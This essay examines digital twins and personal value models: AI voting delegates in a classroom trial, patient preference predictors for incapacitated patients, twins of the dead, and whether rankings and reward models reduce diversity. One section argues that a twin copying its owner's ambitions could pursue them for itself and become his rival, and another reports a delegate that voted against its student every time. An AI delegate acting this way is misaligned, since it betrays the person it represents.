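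Suppose a manager uses a colleague's digital twin to check whether she would object to moving the team's meeting to 8 a.m. The twin predicts that she wouldn't, and the manager moves it. The colleague never learns that the manager checked, so she can't say that she would agree for a month but not for a year, or ask why the change is necessary. Her answer might also depend on who was asking. Relatives guess what an unconscious patient would want because the patient can't answer, but the manager can ask the colleague directly. The manager would do better to use the twin to find out what to ask her. If it predicts that she will worry about the school run, the manager can raise that with her.

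### When a group stands in for a person

A model that has little information about a person may fill the gaps with what it has learned about similar people. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) shows how badly a model can portray people when it is given only their group. The researchers asked four language models to answer questions as members of 16 American demographic groups, and compared the answers with those of 3,200 people, some of whom spoke for their own group while others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

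For several groups, the models sounded more like outsiders than like members of the group. When asked for the views on immigration of a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border. When asked what life is like for a person with impaired vision, the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 18 of 24 comparisons, which covered four models and six measures. For White people, it was 23 of 24. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because online text seldom states its author's identity, so text that mentions a group may well have been written by an outsider.

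The models also gave less varied answers than people did. In 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. They often described non-binary people as struggling to have their pronouns respected, and missed complications that non-binary participants raised, such as one participant's use of both he/him and they/them. Raising the randomness of GPT-4's output turned the text into nonsense before the answers became as varied as people's. Giving a model a name typical of Black Americans, instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman", generally brought its answers closer to what members of the group said.

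These models date from 2023, but newer work finds related problems. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight models, most of them small, and none matched the variety of real people. The models that most faithfully followed their assigned personas exaggerated the differences between personality traits. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also found exaggerated group stereotypes, although its prompts gave the models little more than a label such as "You are a Republican". In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), by contrast, models often gave very similar answers for groups that really disagree. A model can make groups seem too different on one task and too alike on another, and in either case it may misrepresent individuals.

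A detailed digital twin draws on much more information about its owner than a label does. Yet the Twin-2K-500 twins, which had hundreds of their owners' answers, still responded more like twins built from demographics than like their owners. A colleague who consults such a twin may mistake a stereotype for knowledge of the person. They might have questioned the same stereotype if it hadn't been presented under that person's name.

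### Thirty delegates in a classroom

AI delegates that vote or bargain for their owners would replace some conversations between people. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a trial of voting delegates in a 2026 class at Stanford's business school, run by the political scientist Andrew Hall with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew. Thirty undergraduates first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals. In class, each then explained their views to an AI agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and kept a file of their preferences. When the agents voted on the same ten proposals, their votes matched their students' votes 62% of the time.

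An agent can easily beat the 50% expected from coin-flipping. If the students typically split 65 to 35, an agent that ignored its owner and always voted with the majority would match 65% of the votes. Two agents matched all ten votes, which coin-flipping would produce in only about one class in 2,500. One owner had noticed that her agent kept asking about subjects she had already covered, so she told it to ask ten hard, controversial questions instead. The other had told his agent to argue with him. These methods are worth testing again, but thirty students tried different approaches, so some of the success may be luck.

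A week later, the agents met in a simulated legislature to vote on the three most divisive proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens for buying and selling votes, and the students could watch but not intervene. One agent voted against its student's preferences every time, persuaded no other agent to make a deal, and gave no clear reason.

The first test had already made this result likely, even though it sounds like a betrayal. If the errors are independent, an agent that gets each vote wrong 38% of the time will get three in a row wrong about 5.5% of the time, so we would expect one or two such agents in a class of thirty. A classmate who judged the student's politics by her agent's public votes would still have thought she held the opposite view on all three issues.

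Another student's agent switched sides on the proposal she cared about most. She suspected she had told it her views but not how strongly she held them. By contrast, one agent sold its vote on the issue its owner cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two, and he felt this trade represented him well. This success may have been a fluke, since many agents bought votes that would have gone their way anyway. Free Systems concludes that a delegate must know what its owner would fight for, what they would trade away, and which lines they would never cross. A list of yes-or-no answers doesn't contain this knowledge, which Krier's personal advocates would also need to make thousands of deals.

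### Why a twin may not be an ally

Even a delegate that knew all this and copied its owner's values perfectly might not be its owner's ally. Critics raise this objection to Gwern's guardian angel, which is meant to be trustworthy partly because it shares its owner's values. Some values, such as an architect's wish for clean rivers, transfer safely because a twin that copies them will want the same outcome. But if the architect wants to be the most admired in his city, a twin that copies this wish exactly will want the admiration for itself, and the two will be rivals.

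Designers could make the twin want admiration for him instead. It would then have a devoted assistant's values rather than his own, and imitating his writing wouldn't be enough to produce them. Gwern recognises the need for loyalty, requiring that the angel amplify its owner rather than replace them. The critics argue that securing this loyalty is most of the work, and that copying a personality doesn't achieve it. Their objection matters little for a twin that only answers surveys, but it would matter for one that could act for months with its own money and contacts.

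Other people can also use an accurate model of a person against that person's interests. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a popular tutor whose employer runs a model of her when she is ill. The better the model captures what makes her teaching distinctive, the less the employer needs her. If parents are just as happy with the model, the employer may stop hiring her, and may even use it to replace the other tutors.

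## What is gained by preserving a person's values in a model?

Fixing a person's values in a model could be an advantage when the person can no longer be asked about them. A manager can ask a colleague directly instead of using the colleague's digital twin, but a patient in a coma can't answer, so a model that stopped changing when the patient fell ill may be the best account of their wishes that anyone has.

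*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes the set order many Western countries follow when a patient can't make their own medical decisions. Doctors look first for an advance directive, a document in which the patient said which treatments they would accept. If there isn't one, a surrogate, usually a close relative, tries to choose as the patient would have, which lawyers call substituted judgement. If nobody knows enough to do that, the surrogate chooses whatever seems best for the patient.

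### The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model, the P4, to help with substituted judgement. It describes S, a married woman of 26 who is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding six months after her heart stopped. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

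Annette Rid and David Wendler earlier proposed predicting S's wishes from surveys of people with a similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this ignores S's own values and reasons. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, would instead train a language model on data about S herself.

The training material could include a person's emails, blog posts and medical records, and transcripts of conversations with her doctors. While she was well, she might also have answered questions about hypothetical illnesses, or played a phone game that made her trade off things she cared about. After she lost the capacity to make decisions, her family could add what they knew. Developers would then continue training an existing language model on this material, repeating the medical parts more often than, say, her shopping history.

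When asked about the feeding, the finished model would predict which treatment S would want and how she would want others to decide for her, including how much say her family should have. It would also estimate how certain she would be and how strongly she would feel. The model wouldn't make the decision. Where the law gives relatives authority, they would decide whether to use the model and how much weight to give it, unless S had left instructions about that. If she had never agreed to a P4, her relatives might consent for her, or doctors might do without one. Earp and colleagues take no position on which is right.

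### How well do relatives know a patient's wishes?

The case for a P4 depends partly on how often relatives are wrong. Researchers can't check this with unconscious patients, so they ask people what they would want in an imagined emergency and have their surrogates guess the answers. One question was whether doctors should try to restart a patient's heart after a stroke and months in a coma. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a 2006 review by the same researchers of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those the law would assign, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't help. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study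 in which surrogates who had talked to the patient guessed considerably better.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a crude rule based on what most Americans want, which ignored the individual. It predicted that everyone would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. On the questions that allowed a comparison, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates, who knew the patients, were right 78.4% of the time.

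Percentages like these can overstate predictive skill, because on some questions nearly all patients agree. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates guessed whether patients would want a clot-removal procedure instead of a clot-dissolving drug for a hypothetical stroke. They were right 87% of the time, but only 19 of the 200 patients wanted the procedure, and the surrogates identified 2 of them. Guessing "no" for every patient would have been right 90.5% of the time.

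### Tests of prediction by machine

In April 2026 Earp and colleagues were still working on a prototype. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no clinic had adopted a predictor of any kind in the 18 years after the first proposal, but researchers have tested several simpler systems. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues, used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created artificial cancer patients from real patients' answers, gave GPT-4 some of their choices and had it predict others. They did the same for kidney transplants in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026). For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues in Singapore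 built an agent based on GPT-4o, which 15 people trained as their own proxy and tried out on five scenarios about resuscitation.

| Predictor | Whose choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Swiss survey respondents | about 58% |
| Statistical models | Swiss survey respondents | up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, given 28 earlier choices | 50 artificial cancer patients | 70.5% |
| GPT-4, given 5 earlier choices | 605 artificial kidney patients | 80.0% |
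| Singapore agent | 15 people who trained it | 86.7% |

The Swiss study is the most useful because it compared how well machines and partners predicted real people's wishes. The figure for partners comes from Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast whose hosts add that a fair number of partners said they didn't know. They also say that basic facts such as age and sex affected the predictions more than people's stated values did, although the model with the most personal information did best. This modestly supports the idea that personal data will make predictions much better.

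The artificial kidney patients came from a statistical model of the original patients' preferences, so they may have been easier for GPT-4 to predict than real people. The Singapore figure is the highest, but participants stated their preferences at the start of every round, so the agent had fresh information, whereas a doctor might have only a ten-year-old email. Still, 6 of the 15 participants couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them. For people like them, the alternative to a model may be a stranger, so even a model no better than the average relative could help.

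### A prediction isn't consent

Even if a model could perfectly predict what patients would choose, that wouldn't settle whether doctors should act on its predictions. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should therefore do it. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that giving patients the "right" treatment is not the same as respecting their autonomy. Similarly, if someone sells his brother's car without asking, the brother hasn't agreed to the sale, even if he would have accepted the price.

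Annoni thinks other benefits could justify a P4, such as honouring the patient's identity and easing the burden on relatives. Many relatives might welcome the help. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor but wanted to control how doctors used it. The other five would not use one, because they tried to do what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

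In a later reply to their critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) welcome a suggestion that answers Annoni more directly. While people are well, a P4 could draft an advance directive for them to correct and approve. The patient would then have made a real decision, with the model's help. This would not help a patient like S, who never thought about the question, but it might lead more people to complete a directive.

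It is also unclear what a P4 should predict. Suppose a woman wants very much to live but has always refused injections because she is terrified of needles. A model trained on her choices would predict that she'd refuse an intravenous drug. Earp and colleagues say the model should identify the treatment that fits her deeper values, so doctors could give her the drug. That seems humane, but it would make the model harder to test, because researchers could no longer simply compare its predictions with what people say they would choose.

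### What a confident answer can hide

A language model can write "I would never want this" in a patient's style even if she never mentioned the subject. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) therefore has no useful role. If the patient had discussed artificial feeding in her messages, her family should read those messages directly, because training a model on them would discard the date, who she was writing to and whether she was joking. If she had never discussed anything relevant, the model would rely on patterns learned from other people, and her family couldn't tell that it had done so.

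Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would quote relevant passages from the patient's files, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against a treatment. This would work well if S had once written to a friend about her grandfather's feeding tube, but less well if the evidence were hundreds of small remarks about privacy, her body and being looked after, which her relatives would have to combine. A P4 might be better at combining them, and a system could offer both a prediction and the passages behind it. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 citing as its reason an email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. Language models sometimes invent evidence, so the family would need to be able to open the actual email.

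Earp and colleagues also want a P4 to report a confidence level with its predictions. Suppose a predictor is right 90% of the time in half of all cases and 50% of the time in the other half. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but a family needs to know which kind of case theirs is. Otherwise, they may feel they have to prove the model wrong before they can disagree with its prediction. In Cheng and colleagues' kidney study, GPT-4's confidence ratings averaged about 79 out of 100, and 80% of its predictions were right. That is encouraging, although matching averages don't show that its confidence ratings were higher for the choices it predicted correctly.

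Relatives have the same problem, since patients often can't tell them afterwards whether they guessed correctly. Earp and colleagues suggest getting closer to real cases by studying people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers could compare predictions based on earlier data with what these people say shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterwards.

### Margo's earlier wishes

Some patients can still express wishes but no longer seem to share the values they once recorded. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her reported that she read mysteries without following the plot, painted the same picture repeatedly, and was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo, while well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any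 other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's. For example, she might now have pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin would honour the document. He distinguishes people's interest in enjoyable experiences from their "critical interests", which concern what makes their life as a whole good. Margo enjoys her days, but she can no longer judge what would make her life good. Her last competent judgement was that years of dementia would damage the life she had made, and Dworkin thinks this judgement still has authority.

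The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should treat Margo. Many people take life as it comes and don't much care whether it forms a coherent whole. Those who sign such documents may know little about what dementia is like, and they can't revise them once they find life with it pleasant. Dresser also asks whether someone with so little psychological connection to the woman who signed is still the same person, because if she isn't, the document would let one person refuse treatment for another.

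Some evidence supports Dresser's doubts about how reliable earlier wishes are. According to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025), some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Earlier wishes can also rest on mistakes, and a model could preserve a misinformed wish for decades. Meier, a researcher at the University of Lausanne, found that many older Swiss adults overestimate how often people survive resuscitation, and that those who know the true rates are more likely to refuse it.

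Dworkin could reply that people have a right to decide on imperfect information, as they do whenever they sign anything. He could add that an injured person who comes to value life in a wheelchair has reconsidered, whereas Margo can no longer do so. But these replies are hard to accept if she signed because she expected to be frightened and miserable. Her fears didn't come true, so treating her may be more faithful to her reasons than letting her die. If she had written "even if I seem happy", she would have considered this situation, and Dworkin's case would be much stronger. A record of her reasons would therefore be more useful than a refusal alone.

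The designers of a P4 would have to take a side in this dispute when deciding when to stop training it. A model trained only on what Margo wrote before her diagnosis would predict that she would refuse the antibiotics. If it kept learning from what she says now, it would probably come to predict that she would accept them. Earp and colleagues want a P4 to reflect the values a patient held when last competent, but they think doctors should also ask about the patient's present wishes, which may matter in their own right.

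Some people want others to hold them to an earlier judgement. A man with bipolar disorder may sign an agreement while he is well, asking doctors to admit him to hospital during his next manic episode even if he objects at the time. Such agreements are called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast. Fixing his values this way is easier to defend than holding Margo to hers, because he can expect to recover, judge whether his doctors did the right thing, and change the agreement.

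### Twins of the dead and of retired experts

A digital twin of someone who has died or retired can preserve their answers, their style and some of their judgement. Earp and colleagues mention a model trained on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Before he died in 2024, its makers put ten questions to both him and the model, then asked experts on his work to pick his answer from a set of five. The experts picked correctly about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The model had captured much of how Dennett wrote and some of what he would say, but the test couldn't show whether it would have produced his next idea.

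A model can also preserve a person's practical judgement after their career ends. In the 1980s Campbell Soup was about to lose Aldo Cimino, an engineer who knew how to fix the huge cookers that sterilise its cans. Texas Instruments interviewed him at length and turned his knowledge into a program of about 150 rules, which other staff could consult when a cooker failed. The program preserved his diagnoses of faults he understood, but it couldn't examine a new kind of cooker and learn from it, as Cimino could have.

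Changes in the world matter more when the model is of a person's values. Imagine a grandmother who died in 1990 and had expressed disapproval of gay couples in her letters. If her grandson tells her twin that he is marrying a man, it may repeat her disapproval, although many people of her generation later changed their minds. A developer could teach the twin how others changed, but its approval would then reflect their views rather than hers, because she died before time or a conversation with her grandson might have changed her mind.

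In *The Copy and the Guru* (2026), the technology writer Om Malik makes a related criticism of twins of living people, calling a twin "a monument to a self that stopped growing". One of his examples is the investor Reid Hoffman's avatar, which speaks 74 languages and, by Hoffman's estimate, saves him about half his time in the weeks he uses it. Malik would rather have two minutes with Hoffman himself, because the conversation might go somewhere neither of them expected.

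Defenders of these models can answer that letters and diaries also fix a person at one point in time, and people treasure them. Samuel Pepys stopped writing his diary in 1669, more than thirty years before he died, and readers don't think less of it for that. But each entry has a date, and the diary contains no opinions on events that Pepys never saw. A model of a person's values produces new sentences today, so its users can easily forget how old those values are.

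Malik also keeps a private bot trained on years of their own writing, and finds it useful for seeing how their thinking has changed. Used this way, a model is much like a well-indexed diary. The criticism therefore applies mainly to twins that replace someone who could still surprise us. A dead person is no longer changing, so their twin does little harm as long as nobody mistakes its answers for the person's own.

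### When an old record should decide

An old record deserves authority when the person meant it as an instruction, understood roughly what it would mean in practice, and was deciding about their own life. If a man who has been resuscitated signs a refusal to be resuscitated again, doctors should follow it, even if his children object or a P4 predicts that he would change his mind. The record loses some of its authority if the person, like Margo, plainly enjoys the life it would end and had not foreseen enjoying it. A Ulysses contract keeps its authority only as long as the person still endorses it when well.

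Without such an instruction, an old record should serve only as evidence, and so should a P4's prediction, however accurate, or an email about someone else's feeding tube. Such evidence deserves more weight if it is recent, concerns a similar situation and includes the person's reasons, and less if the decision belongs to other people. If a dead father's twin indicates that he would want the family never to sell his house, his children may want to know why, and they may still sell it.

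## Does comparing and selecting value models reduce diversity?

Critics expect comparisons between models of living people's values to make people more alike. Someone choosing an image style may want the one that others admire most, and an employer with a hundred value profiles may want to sort them. By contrast, a family that consults a digital twin of their dead father has no reason to ask whether it is better than the twin of a neighbour's father.

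Their prediction requires all three of these steps: people put their values or tastes into models that share a format, someone uses the format to rank the models, and people then adopt or imitate whatever ranks highest. The prediction is about differences between people, not the range of things any one person likes. If everybody in a town enjoyed the same forty kinds of film, each person's taste in film would be broad, but it would be the same as everyone else's.

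### From a shared format to a ranking

Sociologists use the term "commensuration" for comparing different things by a common metric. It turns differences of kind into differences of amount. If an insurer values Mara's violin at £4,000, the violin can be compared with a second-hand car, although she would never swap one for the other. The insurer needs the figure, but people sometimes show how much something matters to them by refusing to price it, and the figure doesn't record that refusal.

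Value profiles can be compared, but someone has to add a criterion to rank them. Schwartz's nineteen scores can show that one woman gives tradition more weight than another does, but a higher score for tradition isn't an achievement. An employer would add a criterion by sorting applicants by their scores for dependability. Style codes have no readable contents to compare, but a website could still rank them by how many people use them. Popularity is an easy criterion to apply because it works regardless of what a model contains.

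### How American law schools became alike

Law schools in the United States went through all three steps. Nguyen takes their story from *Engines of Anxiety*, a book by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking them, the schools pursued different missions. Some concentrated on academic research, some concentrated on corporate law, and others wanted to support their local community or serve underrepresented groups. Applicants read about these missions, visited schools and talked to people. Having to choose between such different schools pushed many of them to think about what they wanted from a legal career.

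The magazine's formula was based mainly on new students' grades and admission test scores, and on how many graduates found jobs. It did not count helping a neglected community. A school that kept to such a mission fell in the rankings, and donations and student interest then dropped steeply. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools abandoned their original missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the formula.

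Applicants with different aims also converged. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among prospective students and found that the rankings came to dominate most of their choices. Some applicants had a practical reason, since employers also look at rank. But most seemed to care about rank itself and assumed the aim was to get into the "best" school on the list. Nguyen thinks the schools were responding to bad incentives, but he considers the applicants a clear case of value capture.

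Espeland and Sauder (2007) identify commensuration and self-fulfilling prophecy as two mechanisms by which public measures change what they measure. To illustrate the second, suppose a school slips three places in a ranking because of a random fluctuation. A few strong applicants go elsewhere, and the new class has lower test scores. Those scores push the school down again the following year, so the ranking has helped create the difference it measures.

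Schools found it hard to opt out, and even efforts to resist the rankings helped to entrench them. Sauder and Espeland interviewed 137 law school administrators and faculty members for a later article. According to the ABA Journal, they found that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their position, and that many were spending heavily in an "arms race".

Inside Higher Ed quotes the same article as saying that rankings work through "both coercive and seductive means". Personal models usually involve no coercion. Mara loses no income if her film assistant ignores what is popular, and she has no donors to offend. An illustrator who sells pictures is closer to the schools' position, because clients may want whatever style is in fashion. The applicants are a more worrying precedent, because many of them came to care about rank without being forced to. Still, they were choosing a career,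 and employers would notice their choice. Few people have that much at stake in a style code.

### How much switching would it take?

A ranking can remove most of the variety in the models people use, even if every model stays available. Suppose 100 taste models each have 1% of users. A website then ranks the models, and half the users of each lower-ranked model switch to the top one. The top model's share rises to 1% + 99 × 0.5%, or 50.5%, while each of the others falls to 0.5%.

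One measure of variety is the effective number of models in use, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. It is 100 when people use 100 models equally and 1 when they all use the same model. After the switch it is:

1 / (0.505² + 99 × 0.005²) ≈ 3.9

Every model still has users, but two people picked at random have about a 26% chance of using the same one. The chance would be roughly the same if people were split evenly among only four models.

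| What the users do | Share of the top model | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Use all 100 equally | 1% | 100 |
| One in ten of the others' users switch to the top model | 10.9% | 50 |
| Half of them switch to the top model | 50.5% | 3.9 |
| Half of those remaining switch as well | 75.3% | 1.8 |
| Half the users outside the top ten switch, spreading evenly over the top ten | 5.5% each for ten models | 31 |

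The effective number of models halves if only one person in ten switches. The loss also depends heavily on whether people all switch to the same model. A list that sent them to ten different models would preserve eight times as much variety as one that sent them all to the winner, although slightly fewer people would have switched.

These figures depend on the measure. Another version of the effective number, based on Shannon entropy, gives more weight to rarely used models and puts the 50.5% case at about 19 instead of 3.9. The first version is better for judging how often two people will have the same model, and the entropy version is better for judging how much variety remains among rarely used models. Both versions treat every pair of models as equally different, even though people would lose little by switching if the 100 models were nearly identical to begin with.

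### Hit songs in eight separate worlds

The example assumes that half the users switch. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how far people follow popularity when they choose music. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

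Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. This repeated the same process eight times, with the same songs and similar audiences.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among the people who chose independently, with popular songs becoming more popular and unpopular ones less so. The songs appeared in a random arrangement with their download counts. The effect was larger in a second experiment that listed them in order of popularity. Some of that increase may have come from people trying whatever was at the top of the page, but a ranked list of taste models would also lead people to try the ones at the top.

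Different songs also became hits in different worlds. The songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Social influence therefore made choices more alike within each world and the worlds less like one another. If everyone consults one global ranking of taste models, we should expect choices to concentrate in the same way, but without differences between worlds to offset it. Much of the variety between potters, gardeners and jazz fans could survive if each group keeps its own list.

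A follow-up, *Leading the Herd astray*, tested whether false popularity could become real by showing some of its 12,207 participants an inversion of the songs' true popularity. Most songs that were falsely shown as popular became popular, but the inversion did not last for the market as a whole. A value model could similarly stay near the top of a list because it got there early.

The Music Lab experiment is good evidence that visible popularity concentrates people's choices, but it can't show whether their tastes converge over several years. It measured downloads, and a person can download a hit without coming to like different music. Participants could take part only once, so the experiment couldn't track changes in their tastes.

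### When a reward model does the selecting

Developers of image generators often automate the ranking and imitation by training the generator to make pictures that a reward model scores highly. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a user wants a picture that most people would find ugly.

The researchers took 300 ordinary captions and had an AI rewrite each one to ask for unattractive qualities such as blur, gloom or an incoherent composition. Image generators made pictures from both versions. The researchers then gave reward models the rewritten caption and both pictures, and checked which picture scored higher. The AI that rewrote the captions had already judged which picture fitted each request better, and its choices closely matched those of human judges.

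HPSv3, a recent reward model, rated the requested picture higher only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. Five other reward models did so 57% to 85% of the time. Two programs that match pictures to text, with no training on people's preferences, got 91% and 97%, so the requests were not too hard to understand. Training on general preferences had apparently led HPSv3 to rate the prettier picture higher even when the user had asked for the other one.

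The generators showed a similar pattern. Developers had tuned one, DanceFlux, partly towards a general aesthetic score. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the unusual request fitted that request no better than its picture for the ordinary caption did. Flux Krea, a related generator whose developers had tuned it to their own team's taste, did best in its family. Guo and colleagues think this tuning may have left it more flexible, though it also started from a less tuned version. This is a single case, but it suggests that tuning a generator to particular people's taste need not narrow it as much as tuning it to everyone's average taste.

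Famous paintings also scored low. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 on HPSv3, while AI pictures in the conventionally attractive style can reach 10 to 15. This is partly because developers train such reward models mainly on photographs and AI images, so an unfamiliar medium may lower the score. Guo and colleagues argue that the cause matters little, since a generator trained on those scores will learn to avoid the style.

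### Do language models all give the same answers?

Language models from different companies also seem to converge, though researchers dispute how much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested, focusing on 25 of the models. To compare the answers, they converted each into a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical.

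When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The 25 models' metaphors for time appeared to fall into two groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

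Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the answers are concentrated but argue that these figures exaggerate how concentrated they are. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.1, which makes 0.8 look alarming, but Jiang and colleagues call this comparison only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

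The finding that the metaphors fall into two groups didn't hold up either. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river and 18.4% used a sculptor, the next most common image, followed by many rarer ones. Some answers offered several metaphors. In answers from the original study, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

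Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be, which matters more for the argument about diversity. "Time is a river" is an ancient human metaphor, and a classroom of students might produce it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this with a small group of online workers, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

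In another part of Jiang's study, 25 people rated each of several hundred answers, and the researchers compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The two agreed less well when people considered the answers about equally good or disagreed with one another. Where people see several good answers, a reward model may still score one higher, and training will then favour that answer even if no one prefers it.

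### From similar answers to similar people

Models could give similar answers without changing anyone's values. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a loop in which an AI learns people's beliefs, repeats them to everyone, and then learns the strengthened beliefs.

Their mathematical version has n people and one AI, all estimating some unknown quantity. The people make their own noisy observations. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and each person treats the report as independent evidence, although their own belief went into it. Write a for the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and b for the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group becomes ever more confident of a false answer if:

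n × a × b > 1

With 100 people, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1. But an AI that listens to 100 people may well give each of them less weight than that. If it gives each a weight of 0.01, b must be greater than 1, which means people have to trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem also concerns a question with a right answer, so it applies to values only by analogy.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and had them repeatedly consult an "authority" that summarised their own views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the simulated people ended up near one extreme. The researchers had told them how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows how convergence could happen, but not how likely it is.

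To study real behaviour, the researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in the users' own messages, concentrating on moral, political and religious ones. This variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend on the main measure turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to an updated model. When the researchers followed the most active individuals across updates, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

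The timing of the drops is suggestive, because most other influences on users change gradually. But Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Messages to a chatbot are also an indirect sign of values, since a user who stops asking about religion may have found a better place to discuss it.

### Compared with what?

All these AI studies concern systems that each serve many people. Defenders of personal models think the results support their side, since the loss of diversity comes from using one reward model or one chatbot for everyone.

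Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a model trained on pooled choices sides with the majority each time, so someone with minority preferences on length, formality and tone gets responses that fit poorly on all three. Gârbacea also cites research in which people who used language models extensively wrote nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This is closer to evidence about people than a comparison of chatbots' answers is, though an essay written with AI may be more neutral than its author.

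Gwern makes a similar complaint about training that aims at the "lowest common denominator". He argues that the most successful method of learning human preferences succeeds because it doesn't learn any actual person's preferences. He also observes that researchers tend to dismiss disagreement between raters as noise. In one study of summaries, people disagreed up to 35% of the time, and the researchers took this as a reason to let a language model judge instead.

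A ranking that cuts the effective number of taste models from 100 to 3.9 greatly reduces diversity if people would otherwise have kept their own models. But if they would all have used a single default, the effective number would have been 1, so even the ranked models leave them with more variety. Critics and defenders can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether personal models reduce diversity, because they compare them with different alternatives.

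Branwen has also tried to estimate how much a personal model adds to one picture. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* counts the information that goes into an illustration in bits, each of which halves the number of possible pictures. It estimates that the first result from a prompt of one to three words contains under 10 bits of the user's own choices, and that a carefully made illustration contains no more than about 65 bits. Up to 13 of those 65 came from over 9,000 personalisation ratings, and the rest came mainly from the prompt and from choosing between results. The figures are loose. Thirteen bits is enough to pick one of about 8,000 equally likely options, which isn't the same as the information in 9,000 ratings. But the figures do suggest why personalisation is attractive, since it takes no further effort once the ratings exist.

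Personal information makes people's pictures differ only if the people differ and the model records those differences. If everybody votes for the glossy image, a hundred personal codes will all produce glossy images. Digital twins that drift towards the average would also make pictures more alike, even for people with unusual tastes.

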